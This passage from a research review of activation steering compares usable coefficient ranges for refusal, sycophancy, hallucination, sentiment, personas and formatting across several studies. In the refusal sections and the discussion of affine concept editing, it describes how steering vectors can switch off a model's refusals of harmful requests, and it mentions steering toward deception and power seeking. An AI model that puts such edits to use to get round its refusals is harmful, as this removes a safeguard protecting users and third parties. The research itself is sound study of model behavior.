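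Negative steering on refusal also worked less well than the grades suggest. In Llama 3.1 8B, 7 of the 24 negatively steered answers had not ended after 4,096 tokens. Raj removed those prompts before grading, so the average of 2.25 covers only prompts where all three answers ended. If endless output counts as a failure, the coefficient for that model was beyond the usable range on nearly a third of prompts.

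Steering in either direction raises the hallucination score by about 0.22, but a vector that controlled hallucination should raise it in one direction and lower it in the other. Damage to the model could explain both increases, because a model that recalls facts less reliably makes more false statements whichever way it was steered. Random vectors of the same length would test this explanation, but Raj ran that control only on two-option questions. These results give no evidence of a free-text window in either direction.

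The same hallucination vectors did work on two-option questions, even unfamiliar ones. Raj applied them to 150 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and the score moved as intended in 7 of 8 combinations of model and direction. So a behavior can have a window when the model picks between two answers but not when it writes its own.

Breakdown can imitate verbosity as well as hallucination. *Steering Under Compression* (2026) steers models toward longer reasoning and measures how many tokens they write. This steering can make more answers fail, and failed answers can be unusually long, so counting them would make a broken model look well steered. The study measures length only on answers that did not fail and reports the failure rate separately.

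### Where refusal starts to change

*Genesis Steering* (2026) gives a lower edge of the window for refusal by finding the smallest steering strength that flips a model's decision between refusing and complying. In its units, a coefficient of 1 adds the full difference between the average activations for refusing and complying. The study tested several steering vectors on prompts from HarmBench, which contains harmful requests, and XSTest, which includes harmless requests that look dangerous.

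In Tülu 3 8B, the median prompt flipped at a coefficient between 0.82 and 2.46 on HarmBench, depending on the vector, and between 0.69 and 2.46 on XSTest. The ranges for Llama 3.1 8B Instruct were almost the same, at 0.87 to 2.49 on HarmBench and 0.87 to 2.40 on XSTest. Most of the spread comes from the lengths of the vectors, which vary about twofold within each model. The distance the activations moved when the median prompt flipped varied little between vectors.

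These are medians, so about half the prompts need stronger steering. The window's lower edge would be higher if the goal were to flip 90% of decisions. Raj's sweep ended at 2, in units of the average length of seven behavior vectors. The two units match only roughly, but the sweep could plausibly have ended before refusal changes in free text.

### Several behaviors called sycophancy

Results for sycophancy conflict more than those for refusal, partly because researchers use the word both for agreeing with an opinion the user has stated and for giving up a correct answer after the user objects. *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs* (2026) examined how models respond to such objections and found no usable linear direction for giving in. Raj's experiment mostly involves agreement with an opinion that the user included in the question.

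The effect of steering also depends on the topic. Raj's sycophancy questions cover opinions about language-processing research and about politics. In free text, steering shifted answers to the research questions much more than answers to the political ones. Raj also built a separate vector from each set of questions and scored it on held-out questions of the same kind. Positive steering raised the probability of the sycophantic answer by at most 3 percentage points across all eight combinations of model and topic. The results of negative steering ranged from lowering it by 26 points (Llama 3.1 8B, research questions) to raising it by 2. If a usable setting had to move the probability at least 5 points in the intended direction, none of the eight positive settings and only three of the negative ones would qualify.

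*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (2026) predicts much of the variation in steering effect between topics from how often a model agrees with each of two opposite stances. The predictor is the lower of the two agreement rates. A high value means that the model agrees with whatever the user believes, while zero means that it always rejects one of the stances. This lower rate had a correlation of 0.88 with the size of the steering effect across 25 topics. For 12 new topics, the correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.84.

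The prediction was far off on one topic, the ethics of zoos. The unsteered model agreed with one stance 73% of the time and with the opposite stance 87% of the time, so the predicted effect was 72%, but the actual effect was 24%. Still, the overall pattern means a sycophancy window measured on one mix of topics may not apply to another. If the model already has a firm view on most of the test topics, steering will look weak.

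*Playing Devil's Advocate* comes closest to measuring the width of the window for sycophancy. It steers with vectors for critical personas, which reduce sycophancy at positive coefficients, and compares them with ten random vectors. In Gemma 2 27B, the effect of the critical personas is already distinguishable from that of the random vectors at a coefficient of 1,000 and is clearest at 2,000. The study excludes settings where the output degraded, so the window seems to span at least a factor of two. The response is steeper in the Qwen model, where critical personas and an ordinary sycophancy vector have similar effects at 200 and some settings have already degraded at 500.

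### Sentiment and emotion

Sentiment was among the earliest targets of activation steering, but no one seems to have published the width of its window. Turner and colleagues steered models as they continued film reviews, aiming to reverse each review's sentiment. They usually searched coefficients from 3 to 20, then reported results at a tuned setting. They used a classifier to judge whether the sentiment had changed and measured quality by perplexity under a separate model.

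Steering Llama 3 8B toward positive sentiment raised the share of negative reviews with a positive continuation from 42% to 67%, and raised perplexity to 2.5 times its unsteered value. Steering toward negative sentiment raised the share of positive reviews with a negative continuation from 14% to 27%, and perplexity to about 1.5 times its unsteered value. If the experimenter allowed perplexity to double, this setting would be usable only for negative sentiment, though a smaller coefficient might still work for positive sentiment. In OPT, an older model, perplexity more than doubled in both directions.

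*Steering Under Compression* collects the kind of data needed to find a window. It steers sentiment in a Qwen, a Llama and a Mistral model, scores the text with a sentiment classifier, and measures accuracy on about 200 GSM8K math problems at each coefficient tested. This is a rather small sample for locating the window's upper edge. Under the assumptions of the earlier example, the 95% interval for the change in accuracy would be about 4 points either way, compared with 1.4 points for 1,500 questions.

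For specific emotions, *Extracting and Steering Emotion Representations in Small Language Models* (2026) describes three points on the sweep: the strength at which behavior flips, the best strength, and the strength at which the text collapses. The study recommends about 0.005 as a safe starting strength for every model it tested.

In Qwen2.5 models, strengths of 0.03 and above also made some of the output switch to Chinese. The Chinese words fitted the emotion; steering toward hostility, for example, produced the word for "invade". A bilingual judge might accept such text as coherent, but a user who wrote in English probably would not. The upper edge of the window for emotion therefore depends on whether the quality score penalizes a change of language.

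### Personality, personas and public figures

Bas and Novak cover far more behaviors, 50 in five categories, in a single model, Llama 3.1 8B. They built each vector from 200 examples, using five prompts that encouraged the behavior and five that encouraged its opposite, each with 20 questions. They then steered at layer 15 with coefficients from 1 to 20. For comparison, they prompted the model to take on each role. The table gives the average trait scores out of 100.

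| Category | Examples | Steering | Prompting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality traits | extraversion, neuroticism | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Misalignment | deception, power seeking | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Personas | pirate, vegan advocate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures | Marie Curie, Albert Einstein | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results varied a lot within the fifth category, style and formatting. Steering reliably produced double spacing, but it often did worse than prompting at making the model write in capital letters.

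These scores measure only the trait, and the steered text was much less coherent and relevant than the prompted text. Over all steered answers, coherence averaged 49.3, compared with about 88 for prompting, and relevance averaged 44.0, compared with 78.6 and 82.4 in the two models that Bas and Novak prompted. A high trait score could therefore come from text that would fail any strict quality limit. The averages may include many answers from settings that were far too strong, so they don't rule out a window at low coefficients.

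The category averages are also hard to reconcile with the same paper's description of the sweep. Bas and Novak write that personas and style cues reached the highest trait scores, while personality and misalignment peaked lower and declined earlier. If the personality average of 90.8 came from this sweep, personality must have reached at least 90.8 at some coefficient. Personas would then need an even higher peak despite averaging only 67.1, so their scores would have to drop steeply on either side of it, whereas the description has personality declining earlier.

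The averages may come from a different set of coefficients, but Bas and Novak do not say which ones they averaged over. Without that information, we cannot tell from either account whether personality has a wider window than personas. Public figures come last in both accounts, so that result is more secure. According to the sweep description, quality also failed early for public figures.

Hallucination scores were more than 60 points higher with steering than with prompting, while steered scores for Marie Curie and "doctor" were 40 to 60 points lower than prompted ones. Bas and Novak conclude that harmful tendencies are among the easiest to steer. But some of the gain in hallucination could come from the model breaking down, since Raj's scores rose under steering in both directions. The baseline is also uncertain, because the prompted model is Llama 3.1 8B in the main text but Llama 2 70B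 in an appendix caption.

The window can also vary for a single behavior in a single model, depending on how many examples were used to build the vector. Bas and Novak built vectors for the vegan persona from different numbers of examples and tested them at coefficients from 1 to 10. With few examples, the trait score peaked at a low coefficient, while with more examples it kept rising at higher coefficients and the text took a higher coefficient to collapse. A behavior can therefore appear to have a narrow window because its vector came from too few examples.

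### Formatting and other kinds of concept

Fan and colleagues used a single label to judge the trait and the text together. They built their testbed, ASTEER, to train a predictor of steering outcomes. Its 150 concepts fall into three levels of abstraction, with 50 at each level:

- Low-level concepts concern the form of the text, such as emojis, uppercase letters or exactly three bullet points.
- Mid-level concepts concern how the answer proceeds, such as giving a warning or asking a clarifying question.
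- High-level concepts cover personas, topics and overall framing, such as answering as a lawyer or mentioning music.

For each concept, Fan and colleagues built both vectors from 50 examples that showed the concept and 50 that did not. They tried 45 strengths of the difference-in-means vector and 18 of the classifier vector. They used the same prompts for every concept, drawn from Alpaca, a public collection of instructions.

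The successful range depended more on the concept than on the prompt. Some concepts pass abruptly from under-steered to over-steered, so a coarse sweep of steering strengths can miss the window and lead readers to conclude wrongly that there isn't one.

The percentages below are the shares of successful answers, apparently averaged over all the strengths tested.

| Model | Vector | Low-level | Mid-level | High-level |
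|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | Difference in means | 10.3 | 24.1 | 23.1 |
| Qwen3 1.7B | Classifier | 6.9 | 13.2 | 12.7 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Difference in means | 12.2 | 29.7 | 27.0 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Classifier | 14.7 | 29.8 | 26.8 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Difference in means | 9.2 | 20.6 | 19.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | Classifier | 10.4 | 24.5 | 21.8 |

In every row, low-level concepts succeed at most about half as often as mid-level ones. High-level concepts succeed slightly less often than mid-level ones. The gap between low-level and mid-level concepts is the best evidence that formatting is hard to steer, at least in small models, because it appears across three models and two kinds of vector.

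A success rate averaged over a sweep depends on both the width of the window and how often steering succeeds within it. A rate of 20% over 45 strengths could mean that 9 strengths worked on every prompt or that 18 worked on half the prompts. In Qwen3 1.7B, the difference-in-means rates are equivalent to about 5 strengths that work on every prompt for low-level concepts and 11 for mid-level ones. The vectors also differ in length, so a concept with an unusually long or short vector may have part of its window outside the tested range.

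Bas and Novak's description of their sweep seems to contradict this result. They put style and formatting among the categories with the highest trait scores, and they report that a minority of traits, mostly of this type, benefited from stronger steering. Differences in scoring could explain the disagreement. Bas and Novak's judge could give a high trait score to a page of exclamation marks, which Fan and colleagues would label over-steered. If so, steering does produce formatting, but often only at strengths where the model has stopped answering the question. The window's upper edge is then below its lower edge, as with rhyme in the earlier invented example.

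The low-level group's low average probably also reflects which concepts it includes. "Exactly 5 bullet points", rhyming couplets and poetic meter require the model to count or plan, and Fan and colleagues say they deliberately kept some concepts that seem impossible to steer. The average therefore does not show that emojis or bold text are as hard to steer as meter.

### Broad goals and exact wording

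*How Controllable Are Large Language Models?* (Xu, Xu et al., 2026) separates the subject of a concept from how specific it is. Its benchmark, SteerEval, covers personality, sentiment and language features at three levels of detail, with eight concepts per subject at each level. In one sentiment example, the broadest goal is to express enthusiasm, the next is to use celebratory emphasis, and the most specific is to include the word "hooray".

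The experiment used Gemma 2 9B, Qwen2.5 7B and Llama 3.1 8B. A judge scored every answer from 0 to 4 for the concept (C), for following the instruction (I) and for fluency (F). Xu and colleagues then combined the scores with a harmonic mean:

$$H = \frac{3}{\frac{1}{C}+\frac{1}{I}+\frac{1}{F}}$$

This combined score stays low if any part is low. An answer with scores of 4, 4 and 1 gets 2, although its ordinary average is 3. The table gives the combined score for difference-in-means vectors, averaged over the three models, with the unsteered score in brackets.

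| Subject | Broad goal | Manner of expression | Exact wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personality | 2.82 (0.54) | 3.05 (0.97) | 0.07 (0.06) |
| Sentiment | 2.69 (1.32) | 2.56 (1.15) | 0.03 (0.00) |
| Language features | 2.86 (1.10) | 2.77 (0.95) | 0.29 (0.13) |

The three subjects get nearly the same score for broad goals. Language features, such as repeating a point in different words, score as well as personality. The score drops sharply only when the target is an exact word or phrase. This suggests that formatting concepts do badly in ASTEER partly because many of them are precise requirements, not only because they concern the surface of the text.

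The coefficients that Xu and colleagues selected for each concept, using a small validation set, fit this reading. For exact wording, their search returned a coefficient of 1, the smallest value it ever selected, in 56 of 72 combinations of concept and model. If no strength produces the required word, the weakest one scores best because it damages the text least. A coefficient of 1 here therefore most likely means that there was no usable window, not that weak steering was enough. In their examples, the concept often failed to appear even when stronger steering damaged the text.

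The selected coefficients were higher for broad goals, ranging from 3 to 7 for personality and from 2 to 8 for sentiment. In 8 of the 24 sentiment cases, the selected coefficient was 8, the highest value selected for any difference-in-means vector, so the search may have ended too early to find the best strength. Each choice was also based on only five validation questions, so a difference of one or two between concepts means little.

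Xu and colleagues ran a fuller sweep of steering coefficients on Qwen2.5 7B for language features and personality. The concept score generally rose with the coefficient, but instruction following and fluency fell beyond a certain strength, so the combined score peaked at moderate coefficients. The peak was clearest for broad goals, while more specific goals had less regular curves and smaller gains.

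Some methods can get a model to use exact wording. Asking for the wording in the prompt gave an average score of about 3.0. Vectors trained with RePS, which learns the direction from pairs of preferred and rejected answers, averaged 1.3, well above the difference-in-means vectors. Whether a usable window exists therefore depends on both the behavior and the vector, and a better vector can sometimes produce one.

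### The coefficients chosen in 2024

Selected coefficients can vary between behaviors. In an earlier comparison, *Extending Activation Steering to Broad Skills and Multiple Behaviours*, van der Weij, Poesio and Schoots (2024) steered Llama 2 7B Chat toward and away from five behaviors. They tested 14 coefficients from 0.5 to 300 in each direction, at eight layers, and kept the setting with the largest effect on two-option questions.

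They also rejected a setting if more than 5% of the answers were not one of the two options, or if the model gave the same option more than 95% of the time. The matching answer was spread evenly between the two options, so the second rule catches a model whose answers no longer depend on the question. The table shows the coefficients they chose at the two most effective layers.

| Behavior | Layer 10, toward | Layer 10, away | Layer 15, toward | Layer 15, away |
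|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agreeableness | 0.5 | −3 | 0.5 | −1 |
| Opposition to immigration | 3 | −1 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 10 | −1 | 2 | −1 |
| Wealth seeking | 1 | −2 | 1 | −2 |
| Political sycophancy | 1 | −20 | 2 | −5 |

The positive coefficients differ by a factor of 20 at layer 10 but only by a factor of 4 at layer 15, so much of the apparent difference between behaviors depends on the layer. The vectors were not normalized, which adds to the spread. For agreeableness, the chosen coefficient of 0.5 was the smallest tested, so the best value may be lower.

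A behavior can have a large coefficient in this table without having a wide window. Political sycophancy has the largest negative coefficient at layer 15, yet steering hardly changed it. A search for the largest effect can end up at a high coefficient because the vector does little at any strength. The weak result fits Raj's finding that steering affected political questions less than research questions. Van der Weij and colleagues also suggest that the political subject may explain why others had more success with sycophancy.

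In another experiment, van der Weij and colleagues added all five vectors at once, each at its own layer between 11 and 15, and varied one shared coefficient from −2 to 2. Wealth seeking and preference for short-term reward changed about as much as when each was steered separately. Opposition to immigration responded only to small coefficients, and small coefficients moved agreeableness in the wrong direction. The vectors may interfere with one another, but the experiment shows that a shared coefficient can be a poor fit for several behaviors in the same model.

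### Tested and usable ranges

The coefficients below are in different units, so they cannot be compared across rows. Several rows contain only a best value or a lower edge, because the study did not report a full window.

| Behavior | Model | Range tested | Usable range | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy in free text | Four models, 7B to 8B | One coefficient per direction, chosen from −2 to 2 | Works in both directions, width unknown | Raj's judge score |
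| Refusal in free text | Same four models | Same | Negative direction only, with endless answers in Llama 3.1 8B | Raj's judge score |
| Hallucination in free text | Same four models | Same | None found | Raj's judge score |
| Refusal decisions | Tülu 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B | At least 0.7 to 2.5 | Starts between 0.7 and 2.5, depending on the vector | Median flip in *Genesis Steering* |
| Sycophancy on philosophy questions | Gemma 2 27B | Up to at least 2,000 | About 1,000 to at least 2,000 | Difference from random vectors in *Playing Devil's Advocate* |
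| Sentiment of film reviews | Llama 3 8B | Usually 3 to 20 | A tuned setting, width unknown | Turner and colleagues' classifier and perplexity |
| Traits, personas and public figures | Llama 3.1 8B | 1 to 20 | Trait score best at low to moderate values, edges unknown | Bas and Novak's trait score |
| Low-level concepts | Three models, 1.7B to 3B | 45 strengths | Equivalent to 4 to 6 fully successful strengths | Fan and colleagues' success label |
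| Mid-level concepts | Same three models | 45 strengths | Equivalent to 9 to 13 fully successful strengths | Fan and colleagues' success label |
| Broad personality and sentiment goals | Three models, 7B to 9B | Selected values up to 8 | Best values from 2 to 8 | Xu and colleagues' combined score |
| Exact wording | Same three models | Selected values up to 8 | Usually none | Xu and colleagues' combined score |
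| Four behaviors, without political sycophancy | Llama 2 7B Chat, layer 15 | 0.5 to 300 in both directions | Best values from 0.5 to 2 and from −0.5 to −2 | van der Weij and colleagues' share of matching answers |

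## Why some behaviors have a narrow window or none

The usable window runs from the smallest coefficient that produces the behavior to the largest that keeps the text coherent. It narrows when the behavior is harder to produce or the text breaks down sooner, and it disappears when the text breaks down before the behavior appears. A shorter steering vector raises both limits by the same factor, so their ratio stays the same. However, much of the research on why steering fails compares behaviors at one fixed coefficient without matching the lengths of their vectors, so a behavior can seem to resist steering when its vector is just short.

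### Concepts that the output layer can read

Steering may work only when the model's output layer can already read the concept. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, tests this idea with the logit lens. This technique takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and feeds it straight into the model's last step, which normally turns the final stream into a score for each possible next token. If the prompt is "Paris is the capital of" and "France" gets the top score at layer 22, the answer is readable at layer 22. The measure A_lin is the share of N prompts for which this works:

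$$A_{\text{lin}}(\ell) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \mathbf{1}\left[\text{top token of } W\,\mathrm{LN}\big(h_\ell^{(i)}\big) = t_i\right]$$

Here h is the residual stream at layer ℓ for prompt i, LN is the model's final normalization, W is the matrix that produces the token scores, and t is the correct token. The bracket equals 1 if the top token is correct and 0 otherwise.

Billa compared 24 two-way concepts, such as Europe versus Asia, using similar prompts for each. The steering vector was the average activation for the target answer minus the average for the other answer. Billa added it to the activations on prompts with the other answer and measured how much the target answer's probability rose. In five models, the rank correlation between a concept's highest A_lin at any layer and its largest steering effect was 0.86 to 0.91. A_lin in Gemma 2 2B also predicted steering effects in Llama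 3.1 8B, with a correlation of 0.88.

Some of this correlation comes from concepts with an A_lin near zero, which hardly respond to steering. Among concepts with an A_lin above 0.1, the correlation drops to about 0.5 in Gemma 2 2B and Pythia 2.8B but stays at 0.84 or higher in the other three models. When Billa compared five groups of tasks with different formats and numbers of possible answers, the correlation was only 0.18 and not statistically significant. Sycophancy, refusal and rhyme differ from one another at least as much as those tasks do, so A_lin may not rank them well.

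Billa also trained a small neural network to correct the residual stream before the output step, and used the two measures to define three regimes:

- If even the network cannot recover the answer, the layer does not yet contain the concept, and Billa expects every steering method to fail there.
- If the network recovers the answer but the logit lens does not, the concept is present in a form that the output step cannot read. Difference-in-means steering should fail, though a nonlinear method might work.
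- If the logit lens recovers the answer, difference-in-means steering should work.

In Gemma 2 2B, which has 26 layers, the network could recover more than half of the answers in three of the five task groups by layer 11, while A_lin stayed at zero in all five through layer 15. Steering at the middle layer had almost no effect, but worked at later layers where A_lin had risen. An ordinary classifier distinguished the target answers from the others with over 93% accuracy at every layer, including early ones where steering did nothing. So a model can encode a distinction clearly at a layer where adding the corresponding vector has no effect on its output.

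Billa mainly contrasts continent, which steers well, with parity (whether a number is odd or even), which barely steers. The table shows these and three other concepts in Gemma 2 2B. Disruption is the KL divergence on unrelated prompts, which measures how far steering shifts the next-token probabilities.

| Concept | A_lin | Vector length | Gain in target probability | Disruption |
|---|---|---|---|---|
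| Europe or Asia | 0.411 | 112.5 | 0.198 | 0.059 |
| Mammal or bird | 0.415 | 57.8 | 0.132 | 0.010 |
| Solid or liquid | 0.210 | 117.2 | 0.146 | 0.056 |
| Day or night | 0.131 | 97.1 | 0.064 | 0.033 |
| Even or odd | 0.265 | 13.9 | 0.006 | 0.002 |

Billa's better explanation for the failure to steer parity is that the parity vector points away from the word it should promote. When the vector itself goes through the output step, the target token "odd" ranks only about 15,000th, while the target for continent ranks third. A low A_lin is a weaker explanation. The paper's introduction gives parity a value of 0.02, but the detailed results give 0.265, which is higher than the value for solid or liquid, a concept with 24 times the gain.

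The parity vector is also only an eighth as long as the continent vector, so it steered the model much more weakly. If the gain grows in proportion to the vector's length and the disruption grows with its square, as Taimeskhanov and colleagues found for small coefficients, a parity vector as long as the continent vector would gain about 0.05 and cause a disruption of about 0.12. That is a quarter of continent's gain and twice its disruption, so parity probably has a narrower window, though the difference is much smaller than the 33-fold gap in the raw gains suggests.

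Output alignment mainly concerns the lower edge of the window, because it determines how much of the push reaches the intended words. Its biggest limitation is that Billa's main tests use single-token answers such as "Asia", whereas no single token makes an answer sycophantic.

For seven broader behaviors, Raj selected layers 35% to 52% of the way through three of the four models. In the models Billa tested, A_lin for factual answers stays at zero for the first 70% to 80% of the layers. Refusal and sycophancy therefore respond to steering at depths where A_lin for factual answers is zero. For refusal, Billa used a different predictor, how well harmful and harmless prompts separate along the steering vector. Across the layers of Llama 3.2 1B, this separation had a correlation of 0.945 with the steering effect.

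### Agreement among the examples

A CAA vector is the average of the differences within many pairs of examples. It represents those differences well if they all point in roughly the same direction, but may not represent any of them if they point in many directions.

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, tested steering vectors on 36 multiple-choice datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat, mostly at a coefficient of 1. For each dataset, they measured the cosine between each pair's activation difference and the steering vector. Datasets with higher average cosines had larger steering effects and fewer prompts where steering made the intended answer less likely. This happened on about a third of prompts overall, ranging from 3% in the best dataset to 50% in the worst.

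They also found that steering works better when the two groups of activations overlap less along the steering vector. Braun (2025), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same experiments, defines this separation as

$$d' = \frac{\left|\text{mean}(P^+) - \text{mean}(P^-)\right|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(P^+) + \text{var}(P^-)\right)}}$$

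where P⁺ and P⁻ are the positions of the matching and opposite examples along the vector. A high d' means that the two groups are far apart relative to their spread.

Vector length complicates the result for agreement. Write Δᵢ for the difference within pair i and θᵢ for its angle to the steering vector v. Since v is the average of these differences,

$$\lVert v \rVert = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \lVert \Delta_i \rVert \cos\theta_i$$

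If all the differences are equally long, doubling the average cosine doubles the length of v, so greater agreement produces a stronger push at the same coefficient, even if the direction is no better. Braun also found that the more steerable datasets had longer differences. Some of the link between agreement and effect size could therefore come from length alone.

Prompts that steering moves away from the behavior are better evidence. A longer vector makes a small effect larger but does not normally reverse it, so vector length can't easily explain why some datasets have so many of these prompts. Such prompts raise the lower edge of the window because their losses offset gains on other prompts. They can also remove the window. If 40% of prompts move away from the behavior, an experimenter who needs the behavior on 80% of prompts may find no coefficient that works.

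Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the work on separation to 38 datasets and six models with 3 to 14 billion parameters. They divided the squared length of the steering vector by the total variance within the two groups of activations. Within each model, this ratio had a correlation of 0.69 to 0.82 with steerability. They defined steerability as the change in answer scores per unit of coefficient, which again gives longer vectors an advantage.

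Bhattarai and Alhanai also simulated activations in which they knew the concept's true direction. The same ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the steering vector matched that direction. Good separation may therefore predict successful steering because it indicates that averaging has found the right direction. They used only multiple-choice questions and did not measure fluency, so their results can't be used to locate the upper edge of the usable range.

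### Why one study found no link with separation

Bas and Novak's results seem to contradict all of this. Across their 50 behaviors, the correlation between vector separation and steering performance was −0.045, indistinguishable from zero. They conclude that experimenters cannot use easily computed vector statistics to choose a coefficient.

Bas and Novak measured something different from Braun. They first describe separation as the average activation difference between positive and negative examples, but in their list of statistical tests it is the difference in trait expression between the two sets, which would mean the judge's scores for the example texts. If they used those scores, the test did not involve the geometry of activations. If they used activations instead, the measure was a raw distance, which, unlike d' and Bhattarai and Alhanai's ratio, does not account for how spread out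 the examples are.

The outcomes also differ, since Braun measured how much steering changed the answer scores, while Bas and Novak used the average trait score of the steered answers. A model that already shows a trait can score high on that average even with a useless vector. The average may also cover many coefficients between 1 and 20, in which case a longer vector would help at low coefficients and break the text at high ones, and these effects could cancel. The null result is a good reason not to choose a coefficient from raw distance alone, but it isn't evidence against agreement or d' as predictors.

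### More examples and a later collapse

Bas and Novak found that steering toward the vegan persona collapsed at higher coefficients when the vector came from more examples. They also report that the raw activation differences shrank as the number of examples grew. The later collapse could therefore come partly from a shorter vector, which would need a larger coefficient to do the same damage.

The window can still become wider, because the length that disappears is mostly noise. Suppose the part of the difference that all pairs share has length s, and each pair also has its own random part of length n. Averaging over N pairs gives a vector with a squared length of about

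$$\lVert v \rVert^2 \approx s^2 + \frac{n^2}{N}$$

With s = 1 and n = 5, the vector has a length of 1.87 for 10 pairs and 1.06 for 200 pairs. The useful part has length 1 in both cases. If only the useful part changes the behavior and the total length determines the damage, going from 10 to 200 pairs leaves the lower edge at the same coefficient and raises both the upper edge and the edge ratio R by a factor of 1.76.

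In units of relative strength, the same improvement would appear as a drop in the window's lower edge, with no change in the upper edge. Either way, more examples widen the window by removing the part of the vector that does damage but doesn't affect the behavior.

Adding more example pairs helps only up to a point. In most of Braun's 36 datasets, a vector computed from 100 pairs had a cosine similarity above 0.9 with the vector from 500 pairs, and 150 pairs were enough to exceed 0.95. The more steerable datasets reached these levels with fewer pairs. A behavior with scattered examples therefore needs more data, and even a very accurate average may not work well if the behavior has no single direction.

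### Answer letters and prompts that move the wrong way

In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) tested 40 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat and Qwen1.5 14B Chat, with coefficients from −1.5 to 1.5. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half of the prompts, which they could partly explain.

The answer format explained much of the variation in some datasets. Tan and colleagues built the vectors with (A) and (B) as the matching answer equally often, but steering still moved the model further toward the matching answer when it had one letter rather than the other. The favored letter differed between datasets. When the answers were "Yes" and "No", steering tended to work better toward "Yes".

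How far steering moves a model's answer can depend on whether the answer matching the behavior is labeled (A) or (B). This differs from the usual position bias, in which the model prefers (A) even without steering, so correcting that preference would not help. For example, if steering changes the score difference between the matching answer and the other one by +2.5 when the matching answer is (B) and by -0.5 when it is (A), the average gain is 1 over an even split of prompts. The vector appears to work, but half of the prompts move the wrong way. A larger coefficient would increase both movements, so the same half would still move the wrong way.

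In many datasets, most of the variation in steerability between prompts remained after Tan and colleagues accounted for answer letters and "Yes" or "No" answers. They suggest that some behaviors may have no linear direction in the model, or that what people call one behavior may be several in the model. The differences Raj found between sycophancy on research questions and on political questions would fit the second suggestion. Steerability for the same dataset was also similar in both models Tan and colleagues tested, which suggests that much of the difficulty comes from the behavior or from how the dataset represents it.

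### Where the model starts

A steering vector can work equally well on two behaviors and still appear to fail on one of them, because the unsteered model already shows it. With two possible answers, the probability of the matching one depends on the difference between their scores:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(z^+ - z^-)}}$$

The difference z⁺ − z⁻ is called the log-odds. It is 0 when both answers are equally likely and about 2.9 when the matching answer has a 95% probability. Suppose steering shifts the log-odds by 2 in either direction.

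| Starting probability | After a shift of +2 | After a shift of −2 |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28% | 0.7% |
| 50% | 88% | 12% |
| 80% | 97% | 35% |
| 95% | 99.3% | 72% |

The shift adds 38 points at 50% but only 4.3 at 95%, where the opposite shift removes 23. An experimenter who requires a change of at least 20 points would therefore find a window in both directions at 50%, but only in the negative direction at 95%.

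Even when a window exists, its lower edge depends on how often the model shows the behavior without steering. Raising the rate from 50% to 70% takes a log-odds shift of 0.85, while raising it from 75% to 95% takes 1.85. If the shift is proportional to the coefficient, the lower edge is about 2.2 times higher in the second case. No finite coefficient can add 20 points to a rate that starts at 80% or above. The starting rate doesn't affect the upper edge, because the vector damages the text equally in each case.

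Ceiling effects can't explain the failures that Tan and Braun found, because both measured log-odds directly. Tan and colleagues chose log-odds because they expected them to respond more linearly than probabilities to changes in activations.

Billa attributes the small effect of steering toward "she" to its starting probability, which was already about 0.4. This is not convincing, since a log-odds shift of 2 would raise a probability of 0.4 to 0.83. Billa also reports two different gains for this concept in Gemma 2 2B, 0.151 in the detailed results and 0.012 in the discussion.

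A behavior's initial probability may matter most when the behavior requires exact wording. Suppose a word like "hooray" has a probability of one in a million at a typical position in an answer. Raising this to 1%, so that the word appears about once every hundred tokens, takes a log-odds shift of 9.2. Raising a group of cheerful words from a combined probability of 10% to 50% takes a shift of only 2.2. If both steering vectors shift the log-odds by the same amount per unit of coefficient, the exact word needs a coefficient more than four times as high.

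An ordinary steering vector pushes equally hard at every position, so it keeps pushing toward a word after that word has appeared. A push strong enough to produce "hooray" once will probably produce it repeatedly. This could explain why steering rarely has a usable window for exact wording or for exactly three bullet points, though nobody seems to have tested this explanation directly.

### The asymmetry of refusal

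In Raj's free-text test, negative steering lowered the refusal score but positive steering did not raise it. A high starting score would produce this asymmetry, but a ceiling seems unlikely at first because the unsteered average was well below the maximum.

A behavior can be hard to steer even when its average rate is far from 0% or 100%, if the model is nearly certain about each prompt. Suppose 65% of prompts are harmful, and a model refuses each of these with 99% probability and each of the others with 1% probability. Its overall refusal rate is 64.7%. A log-odds shift of +2 on every prompt raises this by only 2.6 points, to 67.3%, and a shift of −2 lowers it by 4.2 points, to 60.5%. If every prompt had instead started at 64.7%, the same shifts would have produced 93% and 20%.

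This could explain a small increase, but not why the average fell slightly. It may have fallen because the vectors, which came from two-option questions, transferred poorly to free text, or because steering damaged the answers.

*Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function* (Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose, 2024) describes the starting point in terms of activations. On a line through the average activation for answers that comply (position 0) and the average for answers that refuse (position 1), a harmless prompt might start at 0.1 and a harmful one at 0.9. Adding the refusal vector with a coefficient of 0.5 moves them to 0.6 and 1.4. The prompts stay as far apart as before, so the coefficient alone doesn't determine whether the model refuses.

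Their method, affine concept editing, first removes the part of the activation that lies along the refusal vector. It then puts every prompt at the same position:

$$h' = h - \mathrm{proj}_v(h) + \mathrm{proj}_v(\mu^-) + \alpha v$$

Here proj means the part of an activation that lies along v, and μ⁻ is the average activation for answers that comply. Every prompt is at position 0 when α = 0 and at position 1 when α = 1. "Affine" means that the scale has its own zero point, so an activation of zero does not mean zero refusal. Ordinary activations are often far from zero.

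Marshall and colleagues tested refusal in ten models. In an example from Llama 3 8B, the edited model answered both a harmless and a harmful request at α = 0 and refused both at α = 1. Over many prompts, responses to harmless and harmful requests were most alike at about α = −0.5 and α = 1.5, so full control required going somewhat past the two averages, which are at 0 and 1.

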